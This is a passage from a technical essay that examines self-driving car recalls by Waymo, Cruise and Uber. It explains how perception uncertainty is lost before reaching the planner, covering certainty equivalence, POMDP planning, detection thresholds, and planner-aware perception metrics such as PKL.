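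That conclusion fits the timeline. Uber expected its software to fail sometimes and relied on a human operator to catch the failures. But in the 19 minutes before the crash, the tablet on the centre console showed nothing that needed her input, and the only alert came too late for her to act on.

The fleet's crash history would have given little warning. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car.

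### Lost history: the hidden police officer, May 2026

In May 2026 a Waymo car apparently failed to treat a police officer's instruction as still in force after a lorry passed between them. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), an article on the car news site AutoSpies, summarises Waymo's filing for the resulting recall, 26E087.

Officers were directing traffic by hand at a junction on 8 May. A self-driving car detected an officer's signal to stop and obeyed it. Cross traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

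The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* gives a shorter, matching account in which the car followed the officer's directions and then something temporarily obstructed the officer. Neither account describes what the software did with the instruction, and each possible fault would need a different repair. The software may have deleted the officer's record when it stopped detecting the officer, kept the officer but dropped the signal, or kept both but given them too little weight against a junction that looked empty.

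Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a report from Waymo that probably describes the same collision, although the public version hides the exact date and street names. According to the report, the crash happened in Austin, Texas, at a junction where police were directing traffic. The Waymo car stopped, went ahead "after cross traffic cleared", and slowed to yield to a passenger car that an officer had directed into the junction. The front corners of the two cars touched. Nobody reported an injury, but at least one of the cars needed towing.

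If the two documents describe the same crash, the crash report leaves out the signal to the Waymo car and the blocked view. A reader who had only that report would see a low-speed bump at a confusing junction and have no reason to suspect that the software had lost an instruction.

According to AutoSpies, Waymo began sending out updates to fix the problem in mid-September, about four months after the crash. It finished on 6 November 2026, too recently for anyone outside the company to judge whether the updates work.

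### Wrong meaning: San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked hard and steered right, but still hit her. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes what happened next.

The car sensed the impact and stopped. Its collision detection software then had to classify the crash, because the best response was to pull over out of traffic after many crashes but to stay put after others. The software took account of who else was involved, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed.

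The software classified the frontal impact as a side impact and commanded the car to pull over. The car dragged the woman forward beneath it. Pulling over would have been sensible after a scrape along the side, but the car had already stopped, and staying there would have been safer.

The engineering firm Exponent, which examined the crash for Cruise, found that the software briefly detected the woman's legs but did not classify or track them, and that it made an error in locating her. The software therefore had no usable record of a person under the car, and it had also mislabeled the crash. A correct record of either might have kept the car from moving.

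Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. The defect had been present since October 2021, two years before the crash. After reviewing old driving data and running simulations, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at one collision per 10 million miles, a test fleet could drive for a long time without encountering the problem, so someone would have to think of the situation and simulate it to find the defect.

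Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car stationary. The company installed the update on test cars with human supervisors and promised to install it on the driverless fleet before restarting service. But the crash had badly damaged public confidence, and the driverless programme shut down, so the update was never tested for long in driverless service.

### Wrong inference about others: school buses, 2025 and 2026

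In the United States, drivers generally must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and stay stopped until the signals end. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping or slowing down for these buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains how this happened.

Waymo's cars had evidently recognised the school buses, since they were stopping for them. But Waymo had also programmed the cars not to hold up priority vehicles, which include school buses. While a car waited, its software sometimes classified it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The planner then drove on, as it was designed to do in that situation.

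The courtesy rule about priority vehicles had worked for years without causing this problem. It became dangerous with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, cars wrongly concluded that they were blocking a bus. The new prediction method and the old rule could each look reasonable if engineers tested them separately. Waymo does not say what the new method got wrong about the buses, or whether it was more accurate than the old one in other traffic.

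Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. The first event that Waymo later linked to the problem occurred on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found this event through its own fleet monitoring. Police or school authorities issued 12 citations for similar events between 25 September and 14 November. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) shows that the agency opened its first investigation after a media report of a single incident.

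Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and in December filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo says the update stops the software from putting the courtesy rule ahead of staying still for a bus, but does not say that the predictions changed. The software may therefore still wrongly identify the car as blocking a bus, but that error alone should no longer make the car move. The update also included other, unspecified improvements to the cars' behaviour around school buses.

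The violations continued. Austin's school district told Waymo that its updates were "clearly not working as intended", in a letter quoted by Government Technology. The NTSB is investigating the incidents in Austin, including one on 12 January 2026, almost two months after Waymo finished the update.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that "a majority" of the Waymo school bus incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. The blog also notes that a query is not a finding and that the total number of incidents is not public.

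The word "majority" is hard to interpret without that total. Most cars ran the faulty release for about two months before the remedy, while the period after it could be almost a year long, so most of the incidents could fall in that later period even if they had become much rarer. Still, a complete repair would have left few incidents, so something else must have gone wrong in at least some of them.

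The later incidents may have a different cause. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026), an aggregated news report, says that in one incident in January 2026 a Waymo car stopped behind a school bus and drove on after a remote worker mistakenly confirmed that no children were present. If that is right, correcting the software's priorities would not have prevented the incident, because the planner was acting on wrong information from a person, as it had earlier acted on a wrong prediction. NHTSA's query is meant to establish what caused the later incidents, and until it does, nobody can say whether the repair fixed the original defect.

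Waymo has replied that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). That is encouraging, but violations lead to citations only if someone records them and acts on them, and schools are closed for part of that period.

### Wrong meaning or wrong priority: closed freeway lanes, 2026

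Construction zones are hard for a planner because a closed lane can be physically empty. The lidar may correctly show free space in a lane that cones and signs mark as closed.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. On 11 April one Waymo car drove past a ramp closure sign into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix, and on 19 April five more did so. Waymo says these cars did not recognise the signs. It restricted freeway driving until it introduced measures to improve the fleet's awareness of closures.

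On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo says the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone.

The "and/or" allows for two different failures. The software may have missed the construction zone, so that the planner treated the lane as open. Or it may have recognised the zone, and the planner entered the closed lane to avoid a hazard it ranked as worse. The filing doesn't specify which failure affected which car, or what the other hazards were. Those hazards may themselves have been false positives, in which case the ranking could have been reasonable for the scene the software detected.

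Waymo's remedy improved the recognition of construction zones, ranked them higher against other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. The slowdown is useful because it doesn't depend on a confident detection. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. It started updating cars on 16 June, began resuming freeway service on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

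In June the safety researcher Philip Koopman wrote in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that construction zones were the third problem Waymo had failed to solve with a quick repair. The dates in the recall report partly support him. The April measures came after cars had missed ramp closure signs, but a month later other cars entered closed lanes between cones.

The problem also continued after the broader June remedy. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo cars had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports, citing California's Department of Motor Vehicles, that the cars entered closed construction zones in Burlingame three times.

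One encounter happened outside a construction zone, on 6 November, when the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on a freeway near San Francisco to clear debris. Potter describes in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* how a Waymo car reached the front of the stopped traffic and edged towards an opening near the patrol cars, until officers moved their cars to block it. Rivers adds that the Waymo car drove briefly onto the shoulder.

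The road beyond the patrol cars was probably empty, since the officers were keeping it clear. A description limited to objects and free space could have been accurate without showing that nobody was allowed to drive there. Neither account explains how the car's software interpreted the scene, so this is only a plausible reading.

In mid-November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway service nationwide and on 19 November filed a second recall, 26E086. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles by Rivers' count, apparently the whole driverless fleet.

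Waymo describes the defect as a car entering a closed freeway lane in unusual circumstances and continuing to drive in it. It has reported no collisions or injuries. When it announced the recall, it said it was still working on a remedy. According to public accounts, the same behaviour came back after the first remedy, but it is unclear from them whether the cause was the same, because Waymo never settled on one cause the first time.

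### Wrong priority: a flooded road, April 2026

Another Waymo recall involved an empty car that drove into a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas, on 20 April 2026. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that was potentially too deep to drive through. The planner slowed the car but did not stop it.

Better detection might not have helped here, because the planner had already received a correct warning about the hazard and its location. Slowing down is often a good response when the software's detections are uncertain, because it gives it more time to reassess the hazard. But a car that slows down and still drives into deep water can lose control.

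The filing does not rule out a perception error. "Potentially" could mean that the software rated deep water as likely or as barely possible. If the software badly underestimated the depth, driving on slowly may have been a reasonable choice given what it perceived. Waymo does not publish the estimate or the threshold for stopping.

Waymo responded the same day by tightening its weather restrictions and changing its maps so that cars would avoid places with a high risk of flooding when flooding was likely. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. In its acknowledgement of the recall, NHTSA (2026) noted that the final remedy was still under development and required Waymo to file an amended report describing it. Keeping cars off affected roads can work well as a stopgap, and Waymo did the same with freeways in November. But it relies on the company predicting where the hazard will occur, and it leaves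 the planner's response to deep water unchanged.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo appears in most of these cases partly because it operates a large driverless fleet and has to report on it. Rivers cites the company's claim that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. In Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), a Waymo spokesperson says they have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Waymo told Engadget that the November recalls were "standard steps" in refining its technology as it takes on more complex driving.

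The behaviour that led to these recalls did little physical harm. Waymo reports no collisions from the school-bus defect or from the closed freeway lanes in the November recall. The flooded car was empty, and the crash at the junction in Austin, if it is the one in the recall, damaged two cars. A Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, but none of these recalls concerns that crash, which NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating separately.

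A fleet can have a low crash rate and still repeat the same error many times, because most errors hurt someone only if something else also goes wrong. When a car passes a stopped school bus, there is usually no one in the road. Waymo points out that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus, which helps protect a child who is visible in time. According to the letter quoted in Government Technology, one Waymo car in Austin drove past a stopped bus just after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The car did not hit the student, so crash counts would not include the event.

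## Why planners act on what they are given

In most recorded cases, the planner handled the description it received as its designers intended. Designing a planner to act on the best single estimate has some justification, because doing so is provably optimal for some problems, and parts of driving nearly meet the conditions.

### When the best estimate is enough

In work on economic planning, Herbert Simon (1956) and Henri Theil (1957) showed that under certain conditions a decision-maker can replace an uncertain quantity with its expected value without making a worse decision. Economists and engineers call this property *certainty equivalence*.

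Lane keeping is a simple example. A car is a distance $s$ to the left of the lane's centre, and its software estimates that distance with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Suppose the cost of moving the car a distance $a$ to the right is the square of the remaining error. The expected cost is then

$$\mathbb{E}[(s-a)^2] = (\mu-a)^2+\sigma^2$$

The best correction is $a=\mu$, whatever the variance. Uncertainty raises the expected cost by the same amount for every correction, so it doesn't affect the choice. If the estimate is 0.3 metres, the car should move 0.3 metres whether the standard deviation is 5 centimetres or 20.

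Control engineers extended the result to noisy measurements in the early 1960s. It holds if the system is linear, the costs are quadratic and the noise is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve). The best control command is then

$$u_t = -K\,\hat{x}_t$$

where $\hat{x}_t$ is the best estimate of the current state and $K$ is the same matrix the controller would use if it had the exact state. One team can therefore design the estimator and another the controller, and the combination will be optimal. A modular driving system divides the work in a similar way.

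Even here, the estimate has to be the mean of a correct belief. If lane detection places the lane centre half a metre too far left without warning, the best possible controller will steer the car half a metre too far left.

### Where driving breaks the conditions

A collision cost is close to zero until the car touches something, then jumps, so it is not quadratic. If a planner minimizes its detour around a parked van and treats the van's estimated edge as exact, it will leave almost no gap, because any gap above zero counts as safe. With a symmetric error in the estimate, the car would hit the van about half the time.

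Engineers usually allow for perception errors by adding a fixed margin, but how much protection it gives depends on the size of the error. With a margin of 0.6 metres and an error that follows a bell curve, the chance of contact is about one in a billion at a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, 2.3 per cent at 0.3 metres and 16 per cent at 0.6 metres. A planner that doesn't receive the standard deviation has to use the same margin in all three cases or guess it from something else, such as distance.

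Averages also stop making sense when the state includes discrete facts. The cyclist in the first section had a 0.7 chance of riding straight on and a 0.3 chance of swinging out. If swinging out means moving 1.5 metres to the side, the expected position is 0.45 metres out, although the cyclist will either stay in line or move the full 1.5 metres. A planner that uses the average leaves too little room if the cyclist swings out, and one that uses the most likely path leaves no extra room. Class has the same problem, since an object scored as 74 per cent bicycle and 19 per cent pedestrian belongs to only one class.

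The car's actions also affect what it can find out. In the linear problem, every control command leaves the estimator with the same amount of uncertainty, but on a street, slowing down and moving slightly left can reveal a person behind a van. A planner that acts only on its current best estimate assigns no value to this extra view.

### Planning over beliefs

The exact way to handle all of this is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. The planner chooses actions for its whole belief about the scene, including what it expects to learn later. In the notation of the expected-cost formula in the second section, the lowest total cost it can expect from a belief $b$ is

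$$V(b)=\min_{a}\left[\sum_s b(s)\,C(s,a)+\gamma\sum_o P(o\mid b,a)\,V(b_{a,o})\right]$$

The first sum is the immediate cost, averaged over the possible states. The second covers future costs. For every observation $o$ that might follow action $a$, the planner uses Bayes' rule to compute its new belief $b_{a,o}$, then finds the lowest expected cost it could achieve from there. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later costs less weight.

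Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a pedestrian is about to step out from behind a van. The penalty is 1,000 for hitting her, 10 for a full stop and 2 for slowing down. If the car slows, it will see behind the van in time to stop. Carrying on has an expected penalty of 20, and stopping at once has a penalty of 10. Slowing down and stopping only if someone is there has an expected penalty of $2 + 0.02 \times 10 = 2.2$. A planner that compares only carrying on and stopping at once would stop at every such van, while the POMDP solution is to slow down and look.

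Solving the full problem on a real street is impractical. If the area around the car is divided into 10,000 cells and each road user can have ten speeds and three intentions, one road user has 300,000 possible states, and two together have 90 billion. Looking ahead also takes a lot of computation. With five actions and ten possible observations per step, six half-second steps produce about 16 billion branches, and the planner has only a fraction of a second to run. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that even the version with a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, so computer scientists don't expect any algorithm to solve all cases quickly.

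Practical planners therefore simplify the problem, and each simplification has a limitation. A well-known shortcut called QMDP assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next action, whatever that action is, so a QMDP planner would not slow down to get a better view behind the van. PORCA, the pedestrian planner described earlier, keeps probabilities for where people intend to go. This helps it plan for a pedestrian who may turn, but not for one who is missing from the object list.

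Another approach is a *chance constraint*, which limits the probability of a collision instead of averaging its cost. *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the common ways to handle uncertain obstacles. A limit of 0.1 per cent allows a 0.09 per cent chance of hitting a child just as it allows the same chance of hitting a cone. The survey also describes a method that gives more weight to the worst outcomes, so it can distinguish options with similar collision probabilities but different severity.

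The method in *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) samples plausible versions of the current scene instead of maintaining a full belief. It calculates the planning cost in each version and estimates how much the car would gain by resolving the uncertainty. Computation can then focus on the uncertainties that affect the plan. But the samples come from the uncertainty that perception reports, so a confident error about a pedestrian would probably appear in every sample.

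### How scores become facts

Most of the uncertainty disappears before any of these methods could use it. According to its documentation, Apollo's lidar software divides the area around the car into a grid, and a neural network gives each cell a probability of belonging to an object. The software ignores cells below 0.5, groups the rest into clusters, and deletes clusters with a confidence below 0.1 or fewer than three lidar points. It then averages the class probabilities over each remaining cluster and keeps only the most probable class. Later it smooths the class over successive frames, which makes it steadier but still produces a single label. The model in the documentation is only a sample, so these values may not match those in any working car.

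A cut-off applied after detection can matter just as much. *ROCAS* (2024), a method for finding the causes of simulated crashes, traced one Apollo 7.0 crash to the cut-off speed below which the prediction module treats an obstacle as still. The cut-off was 0.99 m/s, and the other car was moving at 0.98 m/s. Either raising that car's speed to 1.2 m/s or lowering the cut-off to 0.50 m/s prevented the crash. A speed error of a few centimetres per second, far smaller than the usual errors, could have changed the forecast.

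Message formats also remove some uncertainty. *Planning-Apollo6.0 planning module protobuf定义*, an unofficial copy of Apollo's message definitions, gives each obstacle one type and one subtype, with no probabilities for the alternatives. It includes covariances for position, velocity and acceleration, but marks the obstacle's confidence field as deprecated, meaning developers should no longer rely on it. *Protobuf 消息定义*, another unofficial guide, lists the same field without that mark, so the field's status may depend on the version.

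The defaults in the copied definitions also make missing information look the same as a favorable report. If perception leaves a traffic light's confidence empty, the planner reads it as 1.0, or certain. The perception error code defaults to "OK".

Apollo's planner receives some information about uncertainty. According to Apollo's *Class Architecture and Overview*, from around version 2.0, an obstacle can have several predicted trajectories, each with a probability. Apollo's perception system also uses the reported uncertainty of lidar and radar to combine their position and velocity estimates.

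Autoware's newer interface, described in its *Perception* documentation, gives planners more information. It includes the object record from the first section, with its covariances and class probabilities, and a map of the surroundings that marks cells as "unknown" if the sensors cannot see them. A planner can use that map to slow down near a blind spot without waiting for a detection.

But the planner doesn't have to use these fields. The cruise planner drops most of them, as the first section showed. The newer version described in Autoware's module documentation still ignores the less likely paths of moving objects that are outside the car's path.

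Developers also decide in advance how far Autoware relies on each detector. Autoware's *Perception component design* tells them to set flags for whether the tracker can rely on a detector's existence probability, size, class and orientation. The flags apply to the detector as a whole, so they don't change when low sun blinds a camera for ten seconds. The same document lists "error-free recognition" as a non-goal of the basic design and leaves users to develop it. Autoware's designers evidently expected errors, but the cruise planner treats the object data it receives as correct.

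Autoware's *Planning component design* describes a choice of planners in version 2.0, with the rule-based one as the default. The alternative, a diffusion planner (a neural network that generates trajectories), takes the tracked objects before the prediction module has processed them. Because the two planners take different inputs, a finding about one may not apply to the other. Commercial robotaxis may differ even more, but this is hard to check because their developers mostly keep internal interfaces private.

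### Clean inputs and separate targets

Training and testing can also build in the assumption that perception is accurate. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) says that prediction typically takes deterministic perception outputs, such as boxes and past paths, as input. *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (2025) notes that most work on learned driving assumes accurate observations. Removing the modules doesn't necessarily remove the assumption, since *SUPER-AD* (2025) describes the same problem in end-to-end planners.

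Researchers have good reasons to test planners on clean data. If the object list is correct and the car crashes, the planner is at fault. With a noisy list, a crash could have several causes, and research groups with different detectors could not compare their planners. The planning benchmark nuPlan therefore supplies object tracks that software labelled offline with access to the whole recording. But objects rarely vanish and reappear in such data, so a planner can score well without having to handle gaps in the tracks.

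*Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* describes a simulated run in which Apollo detected a pedestrian and accounted for her in its plan. It then lost her for a few frames, made a new plan without her, and detected her again too late to avoid a collision. A planner designed to handle gaps in detection might have kept the old plan a little longer.

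Separate targets for each module make these failures easy to miss. *MoDitector* (2025), a testing method, measures errors in perception, prediction, planning and control separately. It compares forecasts with the path that perception reported, so that perception errors don't count as prediction errors. If perception places a cyclist half a metre too far to the right throughout, a forecast with the same offset counts as correct. This helps identify which module to repair, but a team that optimised only this score would have no reason to make its forecasts robust to perception errors.

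Several studies describe how faults cross from one module to another:

| Study | System | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) | Apollo 7.0 | Researchers caused collisions by putting faults into the modules' output messages, including wrong boxes and wrong or missing forecasts |
| *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems with Hypothesis Validation* (2026) | Apollo | A wrong forecast for a nearly stationary vehicle made the car follow it when there was room to overtake |
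| *DriveFuzz* (2022) | Autoware and others | Some bugs combined problems in several layers, including one with subtle faults in both perception and planning |

The injected faults were chosen to cause crashes, so they can't show how often such faults occur. The overtaking bug is a better example of what engineers deal with every day. An engineer would see that the planner did not overtake, but the fault was somewhere in a prediction module of more than 29,000 lines. *DriveFuzz* found that such bugs are hard to catch by testing each layer separately, because the symptoms often appear in a different layer from the fault.

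This also makes bug counts hard to interpret. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) counted 548 fixes of logic errors in the planning modules of Apollo and Autoware. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) also reports that failures often concentrate in planning. The planning modules in Apollo and Autoware have about 50 sub-modules each, so a high number of fixes is unsurprising. Some of the fixes may have helped the planner handle bad input, but a count by module doesn't distinguish them from fixes to ordinary planning bugs. An earlier study of 499 bugs, summarised in *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), also sorted them by component, although an interface failure doesn't belong to any single component.

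### One threshold, two kinds of error

Developers could keep more doubtful objects by lowering the detection threshold, but this would also let through many false alarms. Suppose that over a long test drive, a detector scores 1,000 real objects that the car must brake for and 100,000 false candidates, such as reflections and steam. The real objects' scores follow a bell curve around 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the false candidates' scores follow one around 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. These numbers are invented, but false candidates are also far more common than real hazards in actual driving.

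| Threshold | Real objects missed | False objects kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 15,866 |
| 0.4 | 23 | 2,275 |
| 0.5 | 91 | 135 |
| 0.6 | 252 | 3 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 finds 68 more real objects and adds 2,140 false ones, about 31 for each real one. Lowering it from 0.4 to 0.3 adds roughly 700 false objects for each real one. If every false object caused a hard stop, passengers would probably refuse to ride in the car well before the threshold reached 0.3.

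The table also shows why a single threshold is a poor way to decide which candidates reach the planner. With these numbers, a candidate that scores 0.49 has about a 14 per cent chance of being real. Under the braking rule in the second section, the car should brake if that chance is above 0.1 per cent and it would otherwise hit a person. But with a threshold of 0.5, perception deletes the candidate wherever it is. A planner that received the candidate with its probability could slow gently if it were in the middle of the lane and ignore it if it were far from the road.

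Tracking can carry an object through brief misses, but an object that never passes the threshold never gets a track.

Braking for a nonexistent or harmless object is usually called *phantom braking*, and US federal regulators have investigated it several times. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after 354 complaints of unexpected braking with driver assistance in use. That December it began investigating Cruise after its robotaxis braked hard and other vehicles hit them from behind. In May 2024 it opened an investigation into Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after two motorcyclists ran into the back of Zoox vehicles that had braked suddenly.

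These investigations do not establish a defect, and unexpected braking doesn't prove that perception detected an object that wasn't there, because a wrong forecast or an overcautious planner can have the same effect. The crashes do confirm that unnecessary braking can hurt people, so the harm assigned to it in the braking rule can be far greater than a moment's discomfort.

Phantom braking is also more noticeable than a missed object. Everyone in the car feels a sudden stop, and some complain. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian who then stays on the pavement, probably nobody finds out. Developers who rely on complaints and passenger ratings will therefore hear much more about false alarms than about missed objects, and may set their thresholds too high. Uber's action suppression was also a response to worry about false alarms.

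Some filtering is sensible. Autoware's obstacle segmentation is supposed to leave out grass, water splashes, smoke, newspapers and plastic bags. A car that braked hard for each of these would be dangerous in traffic. But how well the filtering works depends on how reliably the software can tell a plastic bag from something solid.

### When doubt makes a car dangerous

A planner has no sensors of its own. The perception system compares data from several sensors over many frames, and if the planner receives only the resulting object list, it has little basis for overriding that list. It could treat every object as uncertain, but then it would have to respond to dangers for which it has no specific evidence.

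If a car passes 100 road users and each independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of moving into its path, the chance that at least one does is about 9.5 per cent. A planner that kept this combined chance below 0.1 per cent would hardly move on a busy street.

Forecasts make this worse because their uncertainty grows with time. If the estimate of a pedestrian's sideways speed has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, the forecast of their position four seconds later has a standard deviation of at least 2 metres. The range that contains the pedestrian 95 per cent of the time is then almost 8 metres wide, more than two ordinary traffic lanes. A planner that refuses to enter any of that space has no path left. Roboticists call this the *freezing robot problem*. Shen and colleagues list it, along with unsafe and oscillating motion, as a result of balancing the demands on a planner badly. The POMDP planner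 avoids some of it by accounting for the better information it will have before it reaches the pedestrian.

Stopping is not always safe either, because a stationary car on a freeway is itself a hazard. Larger safety margins can also contribute to crashes. In three of the other Apollo crashes that *ROCAS* lists, reducing a margin prevented the crash, for example by shortening the yield distance from 5 metres to 2. These were individual simulated crashes, so they don't show that smaller margins are safer in general.

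The perception-guided fuzzing tests of Apollo produced unnecessary stops as well as collisions. In four runs, the car failed to reach its destination, and in one of those it hit the pavement. In some of these runs, Apollo slowed for a pedestrian it had detected late, then followed the pedestrian when it should have waited for them to cross.

A planner that receives a measure of perceptual uncertainty can be cautious only when perception is unreliable. In *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, an agent trained by trial and error in simulation typically drove defensively when its perception was unreliable, but adapted better when it also received the current level of uncertainty. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) also reports better results in complex closed-loop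 scenarios when uncertainty is passed to the planner. However, the agent in the first study received a perfect measure of its uncertainty, which no real perception system can supply.

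## Measuring an error by its effect on the plan

Developers usually score a perception system on its own, by comparing its output with objects that people have labelled in recorded data. This is much faster than a full driving test. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) report that scoring took about four minutes, while driving one detector through a simulator took three days. But most scores don't account for the planner, so a harmless error and a dangerous one can count equally.

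### The usual scores

The standard score is *mean average precision* (mAP). At a given detection threshold, precision is the share of the detector's reports that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold changes, and mAP is the mean of average precision over the object classes.

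A reported box has to fit the real object closely enough to count as a match. A common rule requires a minimum *intersection over union* (IoU), such as 0.7. IoU is the volume that the reported and true boxes share, divided by the total volume they cover.

The *nuScenes detection score* (NDS) comes from nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore. The score matches objects by the distance between their centres, then adds five average errors $e_i$ for the matched objects: position, size, orientation, velocity and extra attributes.

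$$\text{NDS}=\frac{1}{2}\left[\text{mAP}+\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\bigl(1-\min(1,e_i)\bigr)\right]$$

Neither score depends on where the car is going. A false object directly in front of the car lowers a detector's mAP roughly as much as one 30 metres behind it, as Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) point out in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*.

Average precision can rank a more dangerous detector above a safer one. Suppose two detectors each process 100 cars without a false alarm. The first misses five parked cars behind the self-driving car, and the second misses four stationary cars in the self-driving car's lane. Without false alarms, average precision equals recall, so the first detector scores 0.95 and the second scores 0.96, even though the second detector's misses could cause four crashes.

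Averaging also hides rare errors. The pedestrian in the second section had the right position and class, but her speed was wrong by 1.5 m/s. If she were one of 1,000 matched pedestrians and everything else were perfect, NDS would fall by 0.00015. The cap in the formula hides large errors too, since an average velocity error of 5 m/s lowers NDS by the same amount as one of 1 m/s.

The direction of an error also matters. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows two wrong boxes for a truck ahead, with the same overlap and position error. One box is too close to the car and the other is too far away. A planner that uses the farther box may brake too late.

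### Planner KL divergence

Philion and colleagues wanted a planner to decide which errors matter. They trained a neural network on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle trajectories to predict where a car will drive over the next four seconds, given the map and the objects around it. They then ran the network once with the true objects $o^{*}$ and once with the detected objects $\hat{o}$, and compared the predictions:

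$$\text{PKL}=\sum_{\Delta}D_{KL}\bigl(p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^{*})\,\big\|\,p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid\hat{o})\bigr)$$

Here $x_{t+\Delta}$ is the car's position at a future moment. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$, is zero if $P$ and $Q$ are the same. It grows when positions that are likely under $P$ have little probability under $Q$.

A leading detector of the time scored worst by this measure on a scene where it reported a nonexistent object directly in front of the car. The false object made the truck ahead appear to be reversing, so the planner predicted that the car would stop.

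PKL also depends on the car's situation. When the car plans to stay put, few errors can change that plan. In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020), one detector's PKL was 0.13 when the car was stationary and 1.35 at the lowest driving speeds, while its mAP barely changed (0.49 and 0.51).

Philion and colleagues also asked online workers which of two sets of errors was more dangerous, using 75 scenes in which PKL and NDS ranked the sets differently. The workers agreed with PKL's ranking in 79 per cent of 730 answers. This result is encouraging, but it measures intuition about danger, and some comments suggested that workers had misunderstood the task.

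PKL inherits the weaknesses of its planner. The position the planner rated most likely was on average 1.27 metres from the car's real position. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* notes that the planner also receives no route, so it may be unable to determine whether to turn left or right at a junction. The method also assumes that other road users don't react to the car during those four seconds.

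KL divergence also requires the planner to output probabilities. *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) avoids it because some controllers have no meaningful randomness. If a planner always returns one exact path, the divergence between two different paths is infinite. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021) gets around this by blurring the plans, so that the divergence depends on the squared distance between them.

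A more basic problem is that PKL measures how much the plan changes and ignores what the change costs. Suppose the planner gives braking a probability of 0.9 when it has a record of a pedestrian and 0.1 when it doesn't. If the detector misses a real pedestrian, the divergence is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9}\approx1.76$$

If the detector reports a pedestrian when the road is empty, the divergence is also 1.76, even though this error causes an unnecessary stop and the other could kill someone.

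### Support distance error

Deng, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective*, replaced the planner with geometry. They draw one line through the car's centre in the direction it is heading and another at right angles to it. For each line $\ell$, they find the nearest point on the object's boundary $B$, then compare the true and detected distances:

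$$SD_{\ell}(B)=\min_{p\in B}d(p,\ell)$$

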